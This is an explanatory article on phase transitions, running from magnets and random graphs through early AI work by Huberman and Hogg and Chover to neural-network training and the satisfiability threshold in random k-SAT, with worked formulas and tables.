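# Phase Transitions and Sudden Change in Machine Learning: From Constraint Satisfaction to Neural Networks

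## What a phase transition is, and how the term entered artificial intelligence

A phase transition is a change in the collective behaviour of a large system that becomes sharper as the system grows. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C. The molecules or atoms obey the same laws above and below these temperatures, but the material as a whole behaves differently. Physicists developed a general theory of such changes during the twentieth century, and from the 1980s computer scientists applied it to search problems and networks. The term is now common in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program adjusts itself to examples. Researchers use it to describe neural networks that suddenly begin to answer new questions correctly, that gain an ability when built at a larger size, or that change their behaviour after a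 little extra training.

Some of these uses meet the physicist's definition, while others mean only that a curve on a plot looks steep. Two small examples, a magnet and a network of random links, can illustrate most of the physics needed to tell them apart.

### Energy against entropy in a simple magnet

A phase is a range of conditions over which a system keeps the same overall character, such as being a liquid or a vapour. Physicists describe a change of phase with two quantities. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter is what the experimenter measures to tell one phase from the other, and it is usually zero in one of them. Saitta and Sebag (2011), in the encyclopedia entry *Phase Transitions in Machine Learning*, point out that early computer-science studies swapped the two names, and they return to the physicists' usage. In *Where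 the Really Hard Problems Are*, for example, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) vary the average number of links per node in a network and call it the "order parameter".

Take N atoms, each pointing either up or down, and let m be the surplus of ups over downs as a fraction of N. When half point each way, m is 0, and when all point up, it is 1. Suppose that every atom interacts equally with every other and that agreement lowers the energy, so that the energy per atom is −m²/2. This simplified magnet is called the Curie–Weiss model. Atoms in real iron interact mainly with their near neighbours, but this model has a solution that fits on one line.

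Energy alone would bring all the atoms into agreement. Against it stands a matter of counting. There is one arrangement of 100 atoms in which all of them point up, and there are about 10²⁹ in which exactly 50 do. Heat knocks the atoms from one arrangement to another at random, so a value of m that many arrangements share has an advantage. Entropy, the logarithm of the number of arrangements, measures this advantage. Per atom it falls from ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at m = 0 to 0 at m = 1. The temperature T sets the exchange rate between energy and entropy, and the free energy per atom combines them:

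f(m) = −m²/2 − T·s(m),

where s(m) is the entropy per atom. The probability of finding the magnet near a given m is proportional to exp(−N·f(m)/T). Because N multiplies f, a slight advantage per atom becomes overwhelming in a large magnet, and the value of m with the lowest free energy dominates.

At that lowest point the slope of f is zero, which gives

m = tanh(m/T).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at its middle. At T = 1.1 the curve tanh(m/T) has a slope below 1 at zero, so it meets the straight line m only there, and the only solution is m = 0. At T = 0.9 the curve starts out steeper than the line, then bends over and crosses it at about m = 0.53. At T = 0.5 the crossing is at about 0.96. The critical temperature is therefore T = 1. Above it, the effect of entropy is stronger than that of energy, and equal numbers of atoms point up and down.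 Below it, the effect of energy is stronger and most of the atoms line up. They can equally well line up downwards, since m = −0.53 is also a solution at T = 0.9. A small push, or the magnet's history, determines the direction.

### Continuous onsets, jumps and crossovers

This magnet has a continuous transition, meaning that m grows from zero without a jump as T falls below 1. Just below T = 1, m is close to √(3(1 − T)), so it rises steeply and is already about 0.17 at T = 0.99. The power of ½ in this formula is a critical exponent, a number that describes how fast a quantity grows or diverges near the critical point. The magnet also becomes more sensitive to an outside field near that point. Above T = 1, a weak field h produces m ≈ h/(T − 1), so a field of 0.0001 gives an m of 0.001 at T = 1.1 and ten times as much at T = 1.01. The magnet's spontaneous fluctuations grow along with this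 response.

Exponents interest physicists because very different materials share them, a phenomenon called universality. In three dimensions, the exponent for the onset of magnetism is about 0.33 instead of ½, and the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour vanishes with the same exponent at the critical point. The microscopic details do not affect the exponent. This is much of the theory's appeal for AI, since nobody can follow every detail of a large program either. But universality is a result about particular families of systems, and a steep curve in a new system is not enough to show that it applies there.

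In a first-order transition, by contrast, the order parameter jumps. If the magnet is held at T = 0.5 while the outside field h varies, the equation becomes m = tanh((m + h)/T). The state with the lowest free energy has m ≈ 0.96 when h is slightly above zero and m ≈ −0.96 when h is slightly below, so the order parameter changes by nearly 2 as h passes zero. At zero field both states have the same free energy and can coexist. In practice the jump is delayed, because the upward state remains a local minimum of the free energy until h falls to about −0.27, and the downward state remains one until h rises to about +0.27. The magnet's state therefore depends on whether the field is rising or falling, which physicists call hysteresis. A state that persists after another has lower free energy is called metastable. The magnet can leave it early only if its atoms pass by chance through improbable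 arrangements in which about half point each way. At zero field the typical wait for N atoms to switch between the two states grows roughly as e^(0.33N), from some 700 units of time for 20 atoms to about 10¹⁴ for 100.

Some changes, called crossovers, only look like phase transitions. When the same magnet is cooled in a fixed field of h = 0.1, its m rises from 0.19 at T = 1.5 to 0.61 at T = 1 and 0.97 at T = 0.5. The curve stays smooth however many atoms the magnet has, because the field removes the competition between the two directions. Someone who saw only three or four such measurements might well mistake the change for a transition near T = 1.

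### What a finite system can show

Strictly speaking, no finite magnet has a phase transition. Physicists compute a magnet's average properties from a sum of terms exp(−E/T), one for each arrangement of its atoms, where E is the arrangement's energy and T is the temperature. Each term is a smooth, positive function of T, so a finite sum of them is also smooth, and so are the averages computed from it. The averages can have a corner or a jump only in the limit of infinitely many atoms.

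The limit still tells us about finite systems because they approach it in a regular way. Near the critical point, the free energy of the magnet is approximately a constant plus (T − 1)m²/2 + m⁴/12. At T = 1 only the m⁴ term remains, and since the probability of m is proportional to exp(−N·m⁴/12), the typical size of m shrinks as N^(−1/4). The m² term begins to matter when N|T − 1|m² is about 1, which happens when T differs from 1 by about N^(−1/2). So the rounded stretch of the curve is about 0.1 wide for 100 atoms and 0.01 wide for 10,000. Finite-size scaling tests such a prediction by measuring systems of several sizes, rescaling the horizontal axis by the predicted power of N, and checking whether the curves fall on top of each other. In a crossover, the curves stop changing once the system is moderately large.

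A popular tool for the purpose is the Binder cumulant, after the physicist Kurt Binder:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote averages over many measurements. It describes the shape of the distribution of m and takes no notice of its scale. If m scatters around zero in a bell curve, U is 0. If m sits near either of two opposite values, U is 2/3. Larger magnets come closer to 0 above the critical temperature and closer to 2/3 below it, so the curves of U for different sizes must cross, and for the Curie–Weiss magnet they cross near T = 1 at a height of about 0.27. Compare the magnet in its fixed field. There U climbs towards 2/3 at every temperature as N grows, and no temperature separates rising curves from falling ones. A first-order transition leaves another trace: near it a histogram of the order parameter has two separate peaks, and the valley between them deepens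 with size.

None of this works with one size. A single curve, however steep, fits a rounded transition and a crossover equally well.

### A transition without temperature

Phase transitions can occur without energy or heat, as in the random graphs that the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960. Such a graph has n nodes, with links between randomly chosen pairs, so that each node has c links on average. The control parameter is c, and the order parameter is S, the fraction of nodes in the largest connected piece.

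A short argument gives S for very large n. A node lies outside the giant piece only if all its neighbours do. Each neighbour lies outside with probability 1 − S, and the number of neighbours follows a Poisson distribution with mean c (the usual law for the count of many rare, independent events). Averaging over that number gives 1 − S = e^(−cS), or

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

For c = 0.9 the only solution is S = 0, and every piece is a negligible fraction of the whole. Below the threshold, the piece containing a randomly chosen node has 1/(1 − c) nodes on average, which is 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. Above it, the giant piece holds about 18% of the nodes at c = 1.1 and about 80% at c = 2. This transition follows from counting alone, without the energy and entropy that explained the magnet's.

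The threshold is again blurred in finite graphs. At c = 1, the largest piece has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, which is around 10% of a graph of a thousand nodes and around 1% of a graph of a million. The range of c over which the threshold is blurred narrows as n^(−1/3).

A threshold can also move as the system grows. A Hamilton circuit is a closed tour that visits every node of a graph exactly once. In theory, random graphs with N nodes begin to contain one when the average number of links per node reaches ln N + ln ln N, which is about 6.1 for 100 nodes and 8.8 for 1,000. Cheeseman and colleagues generated 20 random graphs for each setting and found that the change occurred near the predicted point and was steeper in larger graphs. A threshold can therefore move and still be sharp, so comparing systems of different sizes requires tracking both the location and the width of the change.

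### Huberman and Hogg's prediction

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, physicists at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, applied this kind of threshold to AI. In *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987), they predicted that large AI programs and models of the mind would change suddenly from disjointed parts into a coherent whole once their connectivity passed a critical value. They had in mind the programs of the time, which were collections of if-then rules or semantic nets (networks whose nodes stand for concepts and whose links stand for the relations between them).

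*Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (Luu, 2017) sets out their basic model. Each process starts an average of z new ones, so round u adds z^u processes on average. The average total is 1 + z + z² + …, which equals 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. The same formula, with c in place of z, gives the average size of a piece of a random graph below its threshold. If the tree of processes has only d levels, the average total is (1 − z^d)/(1 − z), which is finite for every z, so it rises steeply but smoothly instead of diverging.

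| Levels in the tree | z = 0.9 | z = 1.0 | z = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

Raising z from 0.9 to 1.1 makes a tree with ten levels a little more than twice as large, but it makes a tree with a hundred levels almost 14,000 times as large. Huberman and Hogg's practical point was that someone testing a small prototype would have very little warning of this.

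Their more concrete case is heuristic search. A program looks for one goal node at depth d in a tree where each node has b branches, and a rule of thumb (the heuristic) discards each wrong branch with probability 1 − p. The surviving wrong branches form trees with an effective branching ratio z = bp. On average the program explores half of them before it takes the right branch, and then it faces the same problem one level down. For z below 1 and a deep tree, the number of nodes visited per level comes to

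n = (2 − z − p) / (2(1 − z)).

The total work is then proportional to depth, whereas above z = 1 it grows exponentially. Suppose b = 10 and d = 100. A heuristic that lets through 9% of the wrong branches leaves about 465 nodes to visit, and one that lets through 11% leaves about 680,000. A difference of two percentage points can therefore determine whether a program is usable.

*Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (Shrager, Hogg and Huberman, 1987) tested the prediction the same year by simulating spreading activation, a method that psychologists and AI researchers used to model memory. A source node receives a constant input, and activity flows from it along the links, so that the concepts most closely related to the source become active. At each time step a node loses a fraction γ of its activity and passes on an amount set by α, divided among its neighbours.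 The average number of links per node is μ. Huberman and Hogg's theory gives three phases for a network with infinitely many nodes. When α/γ is small, activity stays near the source and soon settles. When α/γ exceeds 1 and μ is below 1, activity grows forever but remains local. When both exceed 1, activity grows forever and spreads without limit. They called the region of space and time that can affect a given node its event horizon, and the transitions are the points at which the size of this region increases abruptly.

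The test used randomly linked networks of 100 nodes, with 25 trials per experiment. In two of the four experiments, Shrager and his co-authors kept α/γ at 1.5 and raised the number of links from 20 to 100. The fraction of active nodes rose gradually, as expected at this size, while its relative fluctuations peaked near 50 links, where μ = 1. In the other two, they fixed the number of links at 20 or 70 and raised α/γ from 2/3 to 1.5. The network always settled when the ratio was below 1, but at higher ratios activity grew until it reached the ceiling at which the program stopped.

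The change at α/γ = 1 follows from arithmetic. If every active node has a link, the total activity after each step is the source's input plus (1 − γ + α) times the previous total. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.6 this settles at 5 times the input, with 0.48 and 0.52 it settles at 25 times, and when the two are equal it keeps growing. Two nodes that share a single link would do the same at the same ratio. The change becomes sharp as the running time and the ceiling grow, regardless of the number of nodes. The change at μ = 1 does need a large network, but Shrager and colleagues tested only one size. A peak of fluctuations in the right place is decent evidence for the random-graph threshold, but the experiment could not show the change sharpening with the number of nodes. Luu fairly adds that the outcome is not very surprising, since the models closely resemble random graphs and other systems in which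 mathematicians and physicists had already established thresholds.

Huberman and Hogg derived a threshold for trees of processes that branch independently, and a phase diagram for an idealised infinite network. They conjectured that real AI programs resemble these models. Shrager and his co-authors added a further conjecture, that abrupt changes in performance should be expected in systems that learn by adding links, but their experiments did not include a learning system. Later writers have sometimes credited Huberman and Hogg's 1987 paper with more than it contains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes it as an analysis of constraint satisfaction, with a peak of difficulty between solvable and unsolvable problems. That description fits the 1990s work on random satisfiability much better than it fits a model of branching processes.

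### Chover and the trouble with finite networks

Ideas from physics had meanwhile reached neural networks separately. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts how the physicist John Hopfield used the theory of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, to build a network of artificial neurons that stores memories in 1982. Each memory sits at the bottom of a slope in an energy landscape, and the network recalls it by moving downhill. Researchers can apply the physics of free energy to a network that has an energy function, but many networks don't have one.

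Joshua Chover, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, studied networks of that kind in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Chover, 1988), a paper he gave at a conference in 1987. It starts from simulations of brain tissue in which activity seemed to change abruptly at a critical setting. His simplest model is an endless row of cells. A cell that has just fired must rest for one step. Any other cell fires if both its neighbours have just fired, and fires with probability p if only one has. The activity at any moment is a stretch of alternately firing and silent cells. At each step this stretch grows by two cells with probability p², shrinks by two with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise keeps its length. Below p = ½, shrinking is more likely than growth and the activity is certain to die out. Above ½, it may go on forever. If one cell fires at the start, the chance of dying out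 is then ((1 − p)/p)², or about 44% at p = 0.6. The model therefore has a true phase transition at exactly p = ½, and Chover showed that more realistic rules can produce one too.

If the row has a finite, odd number of cells, the transition disappears. For every p below 1, the activity eventually dies, because a run of bad luck long enough to extinguish it will occur. In a ring with an even number of cells, the activity can either die or settle into a pattern that alternates forever at every p between 0 and 1. In both cases, the long-run behaviour, which a phase transition classically describes, no longer changes in kind at a critical value.

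The value of p does affect how long the activity takes to die out. Near and beyond certain values, the expected time can become very long, and meanwhile the network wanders among many states in what Chover calls a kind of metastable equilibrium. He simulated 200 cells under the more realistic rules and set off 50 of them. At p = 0.10 the activity died after 115 steps, but at p = 0.20 it was still going after 525, when he stopped the run. Someone watching for a limited time would see two different behaviours and might reasonably call them phases. Chover cautions that the classical theory does not justify the word here, even though the difference is real. His caution is quite relevant to neural networks in machine learning, which are finite and which people nearly always stop before they have settled.

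### From magnets to networks that learn

A modern neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. In each training step, a program changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss on some of the training examples, repeating this thousands or millions of times. Generalisation is good performance on examples absent from training. Most current language models are transformers, a design built around an operation called attention, in which the network computes, for each word or piece of a word, how much to draw on each of the others.

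All the types of change in the magnet can occur in such a network. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous word, with the number of training examples as the control parameter. With the standard form of attention (softmax), the theory gives a first-order transition at around 300 examples, where the loss drops abruptly. With a simplified linear form, attention to the whole text sets in continuously, and the copying pattern then arrives through a crossover. Other theorists have calculated how long a network needs to acquire this kind of skill, but Lavie, Fischer and colleagues warn that a precise timescale does not prove a transition, because a crossover can have an equally precise one.

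For any claimed phase transition in a learning system, then, there are four things to ask.

1. What does the experimenter vary? Temperature, links per node and number of examples are quantities that one can hold still while the system settles. Training time is more awkward, because a sudden drop during training is an event in the history of one run, and it need not correspond to any boundary between settled states.

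2. What does the experimenter measure? A good order parameter tracks the internal change itself. A pass-or-fail score may leap while everything underneath moves smoothly, and a logarithmic axis can make a gradual change look like a cliff.

3. What becomes large? Candidates include the number of parameters, the number of examples, the length of the text and the running time, and a change may sharpen with one of them while another has no effect on it.

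4. Does the change sharpen as that quantity grows? Answering this takes several sizes, or a derivation of the limit. The width should shrink towards zero, measured against the place of the threshold if that place moves. If it levels off instead, the change is a crossover, however dramatic it looks at the sizes anyone has tried.

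## Random satisfiability: a sharp threshold and a peak of difficulty

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of assigning true or false to each variable so that every constraint on a list holds. Engineers use it to check circuit designs, and many planning and scheduling problems can be translated into it. Researchers have studied its threshold more than that of any other computational problem. Much of the early work used simulations of small formulas, and mathematicians later confirmed some of its claims and refuted others.

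Each constraint is a clause, a list of variables joined by "or", some with a "not" in front. A variable with or without its "not" is a literal, and in k-SAT every clause has k literals. Here is a 3-SAT formula with four variables and four clauses:

- a or b or c
- not a or b or d
- not b or c or not d
- not a or not c or not d

A clause fails only when all its literals are false. The first clause fails when a, b and c are all false, whatever the value of d, so it rules out 2 of the 16 possible assignments. Each of the others also rules out 2, and no two clauses rule out the same assignment, so 8 solutions remain and the formula is satisfiable.

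To make a random formula with n variables and m clauses, one picks three different variables at random for each clause and puts a "not" in front of each with probability ½. The control parameter is the constraint density α = m/n. The experimenter measures the fraction of formulas that are satisfiable, then repeats the measurement with larger n.

### Counting solutions

A short calculation shows that 3-SAT formulas must become unsatisfiable somewhere. Fix any assignment. A random clause is true under it with probability 7/8, so all αn clauses are true with probability (7/8)^(αn). There are 2^n assignments, and the expected number of solutions is therefore

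2^n · (7/8)^(αn) = (2 · (7/8)^α)^n.

The expression in brackets equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19. Above that density, the expected number of solutions shrinks exponentially with n. The probability that a formula has a solution cannot exceed this expected number, so almost every large formula above 5.19 has none. At α = 5.3 and n = 1,000, the chance of a solution is below one in a million. Mathematicians call this the first-moment bound, because an expected value is a first moment.

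Below α = 5.19, the calculation does not establish whether a typical formula has a solution. At α = 4.5, a formula with 1,000 variables has about 10⁴⁰ solutions on average, but almost all such formulas have none. The average is high because a tiny fraction of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

There are so many solutions because many variables can be flipped without violating any clause. If an assignment satisfies a random formula, each clause has a 3/7 chance of containing exactly one true literal, in which case it depends on a single variable. The number of clauses that depend on a given variable alone follows a Poisson distribution with mean 3α/7, which is about 1.8 at α = 4.27. So about 16% of the variables have no clause depending on them alone, and flipping any one of them gives another solution. A formula with one solution usually has exponentially many others nearby, and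 the first-moment calculation counts them all.

A better bound comes from counting fewer of them. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the Satisfiability Conjecture for Large k*, describe a count restricted to "locally maximal" solutions, in which no false variable could become true on its own. Every satisfiable formula has at least one of these, since one can start from any solution and keep turning false variables true until no more will go. A false variable is stuck with probability 1 − e^(−3α/7), so the expected number of locally maximal solutions is roughly

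((7/8)^α · (2 − e^(−3α/7)))^n,

which falls towards zero above α ≈ 4.67. More elaborate counts brought the bound down to 4.506, according to the history in Bollobás, Borgs and colleagues (1999), *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition*. From below, researchers proved that particular algorithms almost always find a solution up to some density. The best estimate in between, about 4.267, comes from a heuristic calculation from the physics of disordered magnets, which Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina (2003) set out in *Threshold values of Random K-SAT from the cavity method*.

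### Where the hard formulas are

SAT is NP-complete when clauses have three or more literals. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time (a time that grows only as a power of n) for every formula. Such an algorithm would also solve thousands of other hard problems. But NP-completeness only describes the worst case, and many randomly generated problems turn out to be easy in practice. This led Cheeseman and colleagues to look for the hard ones in 1991.

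They used backtracking searches, which make one choice at a time and return to an earlier choice after a contradiction. Most SAT programs use a version of a method that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960. *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (Cook and Mitchell, 1997) describes this method. On the formula above, such a program might set a, b and d to true. The third clause then holds only if c is true, and the fourth only if c is false. The program goes back, sets d to false, and finds that every clause holds.

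Cheeseman and colleagues studied four problems: Hamilton circuits, graph colouring (giving linked nodes different colours), SAT and the travelling salesman problem. For Hamilton circuits, their program started at the node with the most links and tried the best-connected neighbours first. They stopped each run at a fixed limit on search effort, so their averages understate the difficulty of the hardest cases. For colouring, they first removed nodes that could not affect the answer, such as those with fewer neighbours than there are colours. This mattered because earlier researchers had found colouring almost always easy, but had used graphs that mostly collapsed under such simplifications. In both problems, search effort peaked near the number of links per node at which the probability of a solution approached zero or began to rise from it.

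Their explanation for the peak is still the usual one. With few constraints, there are many solutions and a search soon finds one. With many constraints, contradictions appear after a few choices, so the search can discard most of the possibilities. In between, many partial solutions look promising until they are nearly complete. The evidence was thin in places. The probabilities for colouring came from about five trials per point, with no points inside the transition because those took too much computation. For SAT, the peak faded as k grew, and the only hard formulas they could make were translations of hard colouring problems.

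Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed that random formulas can be hard without any translation, given the right distribution and density. They ran a Davis–Putnam-style program on formulas with exactly three literals per clause and found an easy-hard-easy curve that peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, plotted the same curve for formulas with 200 variables. It peaked where the fraction of satisfiable formulas drops from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Even the hardest formulas they found at low density were many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable ones near the threshold.

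The curve compares densities at one formula size, so "easy" does not describe how running time grows with n. On the right-hand side, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that unsatisfiable random formulas of any fixed density need exponentially long proofs in resolution, the logical system underlying Davis–Putnam programs. These formulas take less time than those at the peak but still become intractable as n grows. On the left-hand side, Vardi and his co-authors ran three different solvers in *Random 3-SAT: The Plot Thickens* and found that the density at which median running time turned from polynomial to exponential depended on the solver, whereas the threshold is a property of the formulas. These results make it hard to sustain a suggestion, mentioned in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF*, that the difficulty reflects a critical phenomenon present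 only near the threshold.

### A threshold in an easy problem

Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that every NP-complete problem has a phase transition with the hard cases around it, and that problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time, have none or have one only at a fixed small size. Their example of a transition at a fixed size was the problem of placing N queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, which has its transition at N = 4. They also reported that 2-SAT, which is in P, has no phase boundary.

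But 2-SAT does have one, at exactly α = 1, as several mathematicians proved independently in 1992. The clause "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true. In a random 2-SAT formula each literal appears in α clauses on average, so making one literal false forces about α others to be true. The negations of those literals are then false, which forces about α more for each. This is the branching process from Huberman and Hogg's theory. Below α = 1 the chains of forced values soon die out. Above it they can spread through a sizeable share of the formula, and eventually some variable is forced to be both true and false.

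Bollobás and colleagues studied the transition using the spine as the order parameter. The spine is the set of literals that some satisfiable selection of the clauses forces to be false. Above the threshold, the fraction of literals in the spine obeys the same equation as the size of the giant piece of a random graph, with α in place of c, so the spine also grows from zero. They proved that the transition is continuous, that its critical exponents match those of the random graph, and that its width shrinks as n^(−1/3). On both sides of the threshold, 2-SAT can be solved in time proportional to the length of the formula.

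Cheeseman and colleagues may have missed this because they simplified their formulas by resolution before searching. Resolution merges two clauses that disagree about one variable into a clause without that variable. Merging two 2-clauses never gives a longer clause, so this step could have settled much of 2-SAT before the search began, and they would have seen no peak in search effort.

The conjecture fails in the other direction too. Deciding whether a graph contains either a triangle or a large clique (a set of nodes all linked to each other) is NP-complete but has no sharp threshold. *Computational Complexity and Phase Transitions* credits this example to the mathematician Ehud Friedgut. In a large random graph with c links per node, the chance of at least one triangle is 1 − exp(−c³/6), which is 15% at c = 1, 74% at c = 2 and 99% at c = 3. These chances don't depend on the number of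 nodes, so the change from unlikely to likely doesn't sharpen as the graph grows. Cheeseman and colleagues had listed the appearance of a triangle among their examples of sharp thresholds.

Physicists soon raised objections too. In *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues (1993) pointed out that the giant component of a random graph appears at a true phase transition, but exploring it never takes more than n steps. They also doubted that the hard cases of the travelling salesman problem cluster at any boundary.

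### Mixing 2-SAT and 3-SAT

Even if the existence of a transition does not separate easy problems from hard ones, its type might. Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues (1999) tested this idea in *2+p-SAT* on formulas in which a fraction p of the clauses have three literals and the rest have two. The mixture is 2-SAT at p = 0 and 3-SAT at p = 1.

Their order parameter was the backbone, the set of variables that take the same value in every assignment that breaks the fewest clauses. For p below about 0.41, their calculation gave a continuous transition at α = 1/(1 − p). At that density the number of 2-clauses reaches n, which is enough to make the formula unsatisfiable even without the 3-clauses. For p above 0.41, the backbone jumps to a sizeable fraction of the variables at the threshold, as in a first-order transition. In their experiments, search time seemed to change from polynomial to exponential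 in n at about the same value of p.

This proposal was much better than a link to NP-completeness. *Tricritical Points in Random Combinatorics* notes that the mixed problem is NP-complete for every p above 0, since it always contains some 3-SAT. Yet typical formulas with p = 0.2 are easy. According to *Phase Transitions and all that*, mathematicians have proved that resolution proofs become exponentially long wherever the mixture stops behaving like 2-SAT, and that the threshold depends only on the 2-clauses for p up to 0.4. The second result means that one can add about 0.67n 3-clauses to a 2-SAT formula just below its threshold without making it unsatisfiable. *Some Results on Random Mixed SAT Problems* (2023) gives 0.703n as the conjectured maximum.

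XORSAT, where each clause requires either an odd or an even number of its variables to be true, is a clear counterexample to the general rule. Its transition is believed to be first-order, but its clauses are linear equations, which Gaussian elimination solves in polynomial time. *Spines of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* concludes that any link between first-order transitions and difficulty cannot hold for all polynomial-time algorithms. The link may still hold for backtracking programs. When a large backbone appears all at once, a program can easily give a backbone variable the wrong value early on and detect the mistake only after many more choices.

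### Measuring the width of the transition

The other early claims concerned how fast the transition sharpens. Scott Kirkpatrick, a physicist, and Bart Selman, a computer scientist, brought finite-size scaling to SAT in a paper in *Science* in 1994. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already reported the same experiments the year before. They tested 10,000 random formulas at each density and size, with up to 500 variables for 2-SAT, 100 for 3-SAT and 40 for 5-SAT. For k of 3 or more, the curves for different sizes crossed at what looked like a single point and became steeper as n grew. They then plotted the fraction of unsatisfiable formulas against

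y = n^(1/ν) · (α − α_c) / α_c,

choosing the critical density α_c and the exponent ν so that the curves fell on top of each other. In this formula the width of the transition shrinks as n^(−1/ν), so a smaller ν means faster sharpening.

| k | First-moment bound | Fitted threshold | Fitted ν | Proven ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.0 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.17 ± 0.03 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | at least 2 |
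| 4 | 10.74 | 9.75 ± 0.05 | 1.25 ± 0.05 | at least 2 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 20.9 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.05 | at least 2 |
| 6 | 44.01 | 43.2 ± 0.2 | 1.05 ± 0.05 | at least 2 |

The curves for 3-SAT matched very well with these values. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took this as strong evidence of critical behaviour, and they acknowledged that the error bars were subjective.

Larger experiments soon showed that the curves do not all cross at one point near 4.2. If they did, the fraction of satisfiable formulas at that density would be the same at every size. Crawford and Auton tested up to 260 variables, mostly with 10,000 formulas per size, and found that at 4.2 clauses per variable the satisfiable fraction fell until about 100 variables and then rose again. The density at which half the formulas are satisfiable falls as n grows, from 4.55 at 20 variables to 4.27 at 200, which lowers the fraction at 4.2. The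 curve also becomes steeper, which raises the fraction, and they expected this effect to dominate eventually and take the fraction to 100%. Between 50 and 170 variables the two effects nearly cancel, and an earlier study limited to that range had taken the fraction to be constant.

A formula can fit measurements well over a tenfold range of sizes and still give an inaccurate limit. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' formula for the halfway density, 4.17 + 3.1·n^(−2/3), gives 4.59 at 20 variables and 4.26 at 200, both within 0.04 of the measured values. But its limit for large n, 4.17, is about 0.1 below the now generally accepted value of 4.267. Crawford and Auton fitted a different formula and got a limit of 4.258.

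### Wilson's proof

The estimates of the exponents were less accurate. David Wilson, a mathematician at Microsoft, proved that ν is at least 2 for every k, if the exponent exists. Wilson's proof, in *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT*, uses clauses that don't affect whether the formula is satisfiable. If a clause contains a variable that appears nowhere else in the formula, one can always set that variable to make the clause true. Wilson calls such a clause a bystander and the remaining clauses relevant.

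Suppose we select b clauses at random from a random formula somewhat longer than the threshold requires. Whether the selection is satisfiable depends only on its relevant clauses. If we add these in random order, the selection becomes unsatisfiable once their number reaches some critical value. But b does not fix the number of relevant clauses, which varies between selections by an amount proportional to √n. Adding far fewer than √n clauses therefore makes little difference to the probability of satisfiability, because the chance variation is already larger. The transition must be at least of order √n clauses wide, or n^(−1/2) as a density, so ν cannot be below 2.

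By contrast, under a rule such as "the formula has at most 4.2n clauses", every clause counts equally, and the change at 4.2n is as sharp as possible. The bystanders prevent satisfiability from approaching this sharpness for large k, so ν cannot tend to 1, although simulations and heuristic arguments had suggested it might.

Extrapolated to 10,000 variables, the width would be on the scale of 0.002 with ν = 1.5 and 0.01 with ν = 2. These figures leave out the constant in front of each law, and the constant in Wilson's bound is extremely small. He proved that for 3-SAT, lowering the probability of satisfiability from p₁ to p₂ takes at least 0.0015·(p₁ − p₂)·√n clauses, which is less than one clause at n = 10,000.

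The small constant also explains why the problem did not show up in simulations. Wilson's formula for the share of bystanders is 1 − (1 − e^(−3α))³, or about 8 clauses in a million near the 3-SAT threshold. Only about one in 300 of the 100-variable formulas that Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested would have contained a bystander. If the fitted width were n^(1/3) clauses, it would not fall below Wilson's minimum until n passed 10¹⁹. So the fit may describe every formula anyone will ever solve and still be wrong about the large-size limit. The behaviour could change at a much smaller n, because clauses can also have too little influence in ways Wilson didn't use, but his proof doesn't establish the size at which this happens.

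Simulations also gave the wrong exponent for 2-SAT, where the proven value is 3. Two groups of fits gave 2.6 and 2.8. Bollobás and colleagues report that the formulas in the earlier simulations were too short to show the limiting behaviour.

### What mathematicians have proved about the threshold

Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition sharpens as n grows. For every k of at least 2 there is a density α(n) such that, for any fixed margin ε > 0 and large n, random k-SAT formulas at density α(n) − ε are almost surely satisfiable and those at α(n) + ε are almost surely unsatisfiable. His general argument shows that a transition that stays gradual, like the one for triangles, must come from small local structures. An unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formula usually has no small group of clauses that is unsatisfiable by itself, so its failure is global.

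The theorem does not give a value for α(n) or establish whether it converges as n grows. In principle, α(n) could keep drifting between the known bounds while the transition remained sharp at each size.

Ding and colleagues closed both gaps for large k. They proved that for every k above some constant the threshold converges to a definite number, and that this number is the one physicists had predicted from the way solutions form clusters. The journal version, by Ding, Sly and Sun (2022), takes up 388 pages of the *Annals of Mathematics*. When k is large, the threshold is close to

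2^k · ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2.

The first-moment bound is close to 2^k · ln 2 − (ln 2)/2, so it overshoots the threshold by about half a clause per variable, out of roughly 709 at k = 10. The slack that makes the count misleading for 3-SAT matters much less when clauses are long, because a long clause seldom depends on a single variable.

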